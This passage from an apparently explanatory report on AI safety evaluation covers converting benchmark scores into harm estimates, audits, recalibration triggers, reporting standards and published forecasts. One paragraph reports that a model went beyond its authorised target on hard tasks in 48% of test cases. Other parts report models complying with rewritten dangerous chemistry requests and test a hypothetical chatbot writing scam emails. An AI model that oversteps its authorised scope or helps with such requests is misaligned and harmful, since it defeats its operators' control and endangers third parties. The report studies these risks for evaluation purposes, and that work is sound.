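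The audit also has to cover the cases that the proxy selects. If a test badly overrates 1% of versions, a random check will seldom find one. But if those versions always score highest, the best of 20 will be one of them 18% of the time. Ma and Zhao therefore recommend repeating the whole selection and checking only the winners. In their experiments on design tasks with known answers, this audit tracked how well the selection worked, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 after 120 rounds of checks. The correlation for the prediction model's *R*² was as low as 0.33.

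In a real case from materials science, an automated laboratory reported dozens of new compounds after following a model's rankings. Independent experts re-examined the evidence and concluded that most of the compounds were misidentified or already known.

### When to recalibrate

Audits can serve as an alarm if the evaluator decides in advance how many failures will trigger it. With a normal failure rate of 1%, 300 checks a month should find about three failures. An alarm set at seven or more would go off by chance in about 3% of months. If the true failure rate doubled, the alarm would go off in only 39% of months, so the problem could easily go undetected for two or three months. With 1,200 checks a month and an alarm set at 19 or more failures, the chance of catching a doubling within a month rises to about 87%.

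Other triggers can apply before failures accumulate. The limits in the table are proposals, and an evaluator should tighten them where the harm is severe.

| Trigger | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| A new or retrained model | The judge's errors on its outputs, and the gap between labelled and unlabelled tests |
| A score outside the range used for calibration | The shape of the conversion, with harder tasks if the benchmark is saturated |
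| The score improves by a quarter or more on the usual test but not on unseen prompts | The link between test and outcome, using a new test |
| A change in safeguards, tools or who has access | Exposure, and how often the defences stop an attempt |
| The share of any risky kind of request doubles or halves | Exposure |
| More audit failures than the preset limit | Every step, starting with the one that contributes most to the uncertainty |
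| A serious incident that no test had covered | The list of harms, and then a new proxy |

OpenAI responded to an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face by building a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The test fills a gap, but there is no conversion yet from its score to a number of real incidents. One incident is not enough to show how many a 48% rate corresponds to, or how many a drop to zero would prevent.

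Developers release models faster than large trials on people can be repeated, so they can't recalibrate every step for every release. Checking the judge, the test label and the mix of requests takes little enough work to do each time. If a check fails and recalibration has to wait, the evaluator should widen the range for the affected step or, if the old data no longer support any range, withdraw the estimate of harm and report only the test score.

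## What to put in the report

A report can describe a test result, compare two systems, set an upper limit on a harm, or estimate the harm itself. These claims need different evidence, and readers can easily mistake one for another. For example, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI built with the US government's AI testing centre. Scale's research lead said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice can get from a model. Models answer about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best ones about 67%. These headline results are proxies, and estimating uplift from them would require a trial on people.

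### Four kinds of claim

The examples in the table come from an invented chatbot test that a later example reports in full.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy result | The chatbot wrote a usable scam email for 30 of 600 test requests | Raw counts, a description of the requests, and a check of the judge |
| Comparison | The new version does this less often than the old one | Equivalent requests and conditions, the judge's accuracy on each version, and an interval for the difference |
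| One-sided bound | The chatbot writes fewer than 200 such emails per million conversations | A defensible worst case for every step, and a limit chosen before the test |
| Converted estimate | The chatbot writes about 50 per million conversations, with a range of 16 to 160 | A calibrated conversion with its source and range |

A comparison of harm, as opposed to scores, also needs a reason to believe that the same conversion applies to both systems.

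A claim of "no difference" is also a comparison, and small tests often can't support it. Suppose two versions each write 30 usable emails in response to 600 requests. The new version's true rate could still be about 2.5 percentage points higher than the old one's, which would mean 50% more usable emails. To have an 80% chance of showing that the new version's rate is less than 1 point higher, the evaluator would need about 5,900 requests per version.

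*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audits 17 published claims that shrinking a model barely changes its quality. It checks whether each test was large enough to detect the difference claimed to be negligible, and whether anyone had set a tolerance independently of the result. According to the audit, several of the claims are very probably correct, but a claim can be correct even if the test offered for it doesn't support it.

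One-sided bounds need less evidence than estimates because only the pessimistic end of each step matters. Some tests, like the inability tests described earlier, are strong evidence in only one direction. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, gives an example. Evaluators register in advance that a score below 60%, the level of novices with some science education, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting skill. A higher score would be only minor evidence that the model has the skill, because multiple-choice questions are much easier than helping with real laboratory work.

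An evaluator should report only the proxy result if they can't defend even the ends of a range for one of the steps. This can happen because nobody has studied the step, or because the only data come from different users or defences and nothing shows how much the difference matters. A wide range is still worth reporting. If it runs from negligible to unacceptable, the reader learns that the evidence doesn't settle the decision.

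### "Observed rate" or "probability"

Yu and colleagues recommend describing benchmark results with terms such as "observed frequency" or "empirical rate" instead of "probability". In safety engineering, a probability is an estimate that allows for uncertainty, changing conditions and failures that depend on one another, whereas the failure rate on a fixed list of prompts allows for none of these.

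The word can also suggest that each request has a 5% chance of success, even if the chatbot always complies with the same 30 of the 600 requests and always refuses the rest.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends reporting how much an AI agent's results vary between runs, because failures are easier for developers to fix when they always occur on the same tasks. The researchers run every task five times to see whether an agent fails on the same tasks or on different ones each time.

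The report also needs to state which set of requests an observed rate describes. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. If the chatbot always complies with the same 30 of the benchmark's 600 requests, its rate on the benchmark is exactly 5%. Its rate on similar requests has a 95% interval of about 3.5% to 7.1%, because a different 600 requests might have given a different count. NIST notes that two models can differ clearly on the benchmark but not on the wider set. Even the wider set contains only requests like the test designer's, which may be unlike those of real users.

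"Probability" is the right word once the evaluator has included the conversion and its uncertainty, as in the earlier example of a 9% chance that a chatbot's harm rate exceeds a limit.

### What readers need to check the claim

A proxy result needs only some of the items below, while a converted estimate needs all of them.

| Item | What it lets the reader check |
|---|---|
| Target and unit | Whether the estimate concerns the harm they have to decide about |
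| Proxy and judge | How close the test is to that harm, and how reliable the count is |
| Raw counts | The rate and its interval |
| Source and date of the conversion | Whether models, users or defences have changed since |
| Range of the conversion | Whether the result could cross the limit |
| Population behind the conversion | Whether their own users are similar |
| Safeguards on or off | Whether the result describes ordinary use or someone who has got past the safeguards |
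| Omissions | Which harms they would have to add |
| What would change the conclusion | Whether any plausible result could have changed it |

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should report results both with and without safeguards. They tested older models on chemistry questions harmless enough to pass the safety filters, then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70% to 75% of the harmless versions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Reporting only the harmless versions would have made the two models look equally dangerous, while reporting only the dangerous requests would not have shown how much o1 could help someone who got past its safeguards.

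Raw counts are more useful when the report also describes individual cases. The Princeton researchers read complete records of AI agents in a customer-service test and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. The final scores did not show this, even though a wrong charge and a badly formatted answer do very different amounts of damage.

An evaluation's omissions are easy to list, but the list is often missing. Yu and colleagues found explicit documentation of blind spots for only 72 of 210 safety benchmarks (34%).

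For the last item, McCaslin and colleagues suggest naming the results that would have led to a different conclusion, and registering them publicly or with a credible third party before the test. In their example, a developer would move a model to a higher risk level if it met three of five conditions. Two of the conditions are that the model raises novices' success by at least 30 percentage points and that testers get past its safeguards in at least 40% of attempts.

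Some details could help attackers. McCaslin and colleagues let developers leave these out of the public report if they show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and the report includes a statement from that body.

### One result, reported three ways

In the invented test, the old version of the chatbot wrote a usable scam email for 36 of 600 requests and the new version for 30 of another 600 of the same kind. A misleading report might read:

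> The new version is 95% safe against fraud. It lowers the probability of a scam by 17%.

The 95% figure is the share of test requests that produced no usable email. It doesn't measure safety against fraud. The 17% figure is the drop from 36 to 30, but the 95% interval for that change runs from a 48% decrease to a 33% increase. The report also omits whether the safeguards were on.

An adequate report makes a smaller claim:

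> With its safeguards on, the new version wrote a ready-to-send scam email for 30 of 600 test requests (5.0%, 95% interval 3.5% to 7.1%). The old version did so for 36 of 600 similar requests, a difference that could be due to chance. The test does not show how many scam emails the chatbot will write in real use, or how much money people will lose.

Everything in this version follows from the test, and a reader can recalculate the interval. But it doesn't help someone who has to decide whether the chatbot will stay below a limit in real use. A full report does:

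> With its safeguards on, the new version will write about 50 ready-to-send scam emails per million conversations in the 12 months after release (95% range: 16 to 160). Before the test, the company set a limit of 200 for the upper end of this range. Two reviewers read the replies to 600 requests and counted 30 usable emails, with a third reviewer deciding the nine replies on which they disagreed. Without safeguards, the model wrote a usable email for 420 of the requests. Each percentage point in the test corresponds to 10 emails per million conversations, because in September 2026 the old version scored 6.0% in the test and wrote six such emails in 100,000 random conversations. Chance makes this conversion uncertain by a factor of 2.4 each way. The evaluators widened the range to a factor of three because the judge model that screened the conversations may have missed some emails, and because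 the new version may behave differently. The estimate covers English text conversations on US consumer accounts. It leaves out other languages, business accounts, tricks that scammers learn after release, and the money victims lose, but includes emails that people could have written with other tools. The upper end would exceed the limit if the test had produced 39 or more usable emails, or if scam requests became 30% more common. The estimate no longer applies if the model or its safeguards change.

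A reader can now reproduce the estimate (5.0 × 10 = 50) and disagree with a specific part of it. Someone who thinks the screening missed half of the emails can double the estimate to 100, which puts the upper end at about 320, above the limit. The full report converts the test result into a number of emails in real use but not into dollars lost, because the evaluators have no data on how much money each email costs its victims.

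### What current standards ask for

Under the main standards, evaluators should acknowledge that a test is a proxy, but they need to say less about how its results convert to the harm-relevant quantity. In January 2026, NIST published draft guidance, AI 800-2, which *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes as preliminary and voluntary. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), the draft recommends that evaluators document whether a benchmark matches their goal directly or is only a proxy, report uncertainty, and avoid stretching results beyond their scope.

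In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the EU, the UK and the US, recommend that evaluators record whether a benchmark measures the thing of interest, is conceptually related to it, or predicts a later outcome. For a related benchmark, they recommend building evidence for the relationship from use cases, descriptions of possible attacks and expert knowledge. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results, which would include converting a benchmark score into a harm-relevant quantity.

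STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, goes further and scores a report zero, half a point or one point on each of 28 criteria. For full credit, a developer must justify each test as a measure of the dangerous capability, note major differences from real-world capabilities, and state which scores would indicate that the capability is present or absent. The developer must also connect the results to a conclusion about risk, but that conclusion can be a level such as "medium". STREAM assesses only the quality of reporting, so a report can score full marks even if its risk assessment is badly flawed.

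A voluntary EU code of practice gives developers of the most advanced models a way to meet their duties under the AI Act. The International Network notes that the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate external validity, meaning that test results also hold in real-world conditions. A template from METR (2025), based partly on the code, also includes appropriate safety margins. External validity covers only one part of the conversion, the step from the test to behaviour in real use.

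According to *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), developers will often need methods that are at least state of the art, unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk. A developer whose upper bound on the harm is clearly acceptable therefore doesn't need an elaborate model to estimate it.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Each report included useful details that the others left out.

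The late-2026 assessments described earlier end in levels, such as OpenAI's "Critical" for cybersecurity, or in experts' opinions. A level helps developers decide which safeguards to apply, but outsiders can't tell how close the decision was unless the developer has published the scores that separate one level from the next. OpenAI's replay forecasts come closest to a converted estimate, though they give rates of misbehaviour rather than the damage it does.

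Standards bodies are starting to consider more than scores. In August 2026, NIST announced a framework for assessing the real-world impact and outcomes of AI systems (NIST, 2026).

### The objection that converted numbers are falsely precise

Critics of converted estimates worry that a number looks like a measurement even when it comes mostly from judgement. Ranges and explanations also tend to disappear when others repeat the number. The news article that confused odds with probability and the web summary that misattributed the bioterrorism estimates, both discussed earlier, are examples.

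Readers who get only a score will convert it themselves. Someone who learns that a chatbot "fails 5% of the time" might expect 50,000 scam emails per million conversations, which is 1,000 times the estimate in the full report. Someone else might read "95% safe" and expect almost none. Nobody can correct these conversions because the readers haven't written them down.

To show how their results could guide decisions, Bowen and colleagues chose limits of 60% for chemistry knowledge and 20% for compliance with dangerous requests. They call these limits arbitrary but still conclude that o1 appears safe for controlled access and that GPT-4o is a serious concern. If the knowledge limit had been 80%, no model they tested would have exceeded it.

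Benchmark designers can't prevent this by intending their scores only for research. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that companies often report benchmark results for commercial products anyway. They identified 57 ways a benchmark can mislead someone making a decision, and found significant risks in all 26 benchmarks they scored. Their own scores also rest on expert judgement, and five reviewers who scored the same benchmark agreed only moderately.

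The reply is convincing when the evaluator has data for the conversion, as in the scam example. A verbal label such as "low risk" wouldn't be a more modest claim than "16 to 160 emails", because it also depends on a conversion, which readers can't check. The objection is stronger when a central step is a guess, because the best estimate then reflects the guesser's assumptions more than the system.

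In that case, the evaluator can report how large the conversion factor would have to be to change the decision. With a test rate of 5% and a limit of 200 emails per million conversations, the break-even factor is 40 emails per percentage point. Readers can then judge whether a factor that high is plausible, and the evaluator doesn't have to claim a best estimate. If the evaluator does give an estimate, it should be rounded and appear in the same sentence as its range, so that anyone who quotes it is more likely to quote both.

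### Publishing predictions and scoring them

A converted estimate is also a prediction, and a developer can earn trust by publishing it before release and reporting later how accurate it was. Williams and colleagues suggest putting both the predictions and the later checks in system cards. They propose three questions for the check:

- Did any important misbehaviour appear that was missing from the list?
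- Did each known kind become more or less common, as predicted?
- How close was each predicted rate to the real one?

Suppose reviewers find that the new version wrote 120 usable scam emails in its first million conversations. The forecast of 50 was too low by a factor of 2.4, but the result is within the range of 16 to 160. Predicting no change from the old version's rate of 60 would have been slightly better, off by a factor of 2. A developer should always report a simple comparison like this, because a complicated conversion adds little if it predicts no better.

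One forecast can't show whether a developer's ranges are well calibrated. If a developer publishes 20 independent forecasts with 95% ranges, about one result should fall outside its range. If four or more do, the developer should widen future ranges, because that many misses would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. Counting misses alone would reward very wide ranges. A logarithmic score avoids this because it is based on the probability the forecast gave to the actual result, and a very wide range spreads probability too thinly to score well. Williams and colleagues used a score of this kind for their registered tests.

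The developer should date the forecast, deposit a copy with someone outside the company, and publish any later revision alongside the original. It should also list the safeguards it assumed when making the forecast. If a worrying forecast leads the developer to strengthen those safeguards, a low rate after release doesn't show that the forecast was wrong.

STREAM already asks developers to predict how much better a model might perform within three to six months of release, as users find ways to get more out of it. Predictions about harm are harder to score than these predictions about capability. A developer who forecasts harm and cancels the release never learns whether the forecast was right, and the most serious harms may not occur for years. For those harms, as with the outbreak forecasts, only predictions about earlier steps can be scored soon.
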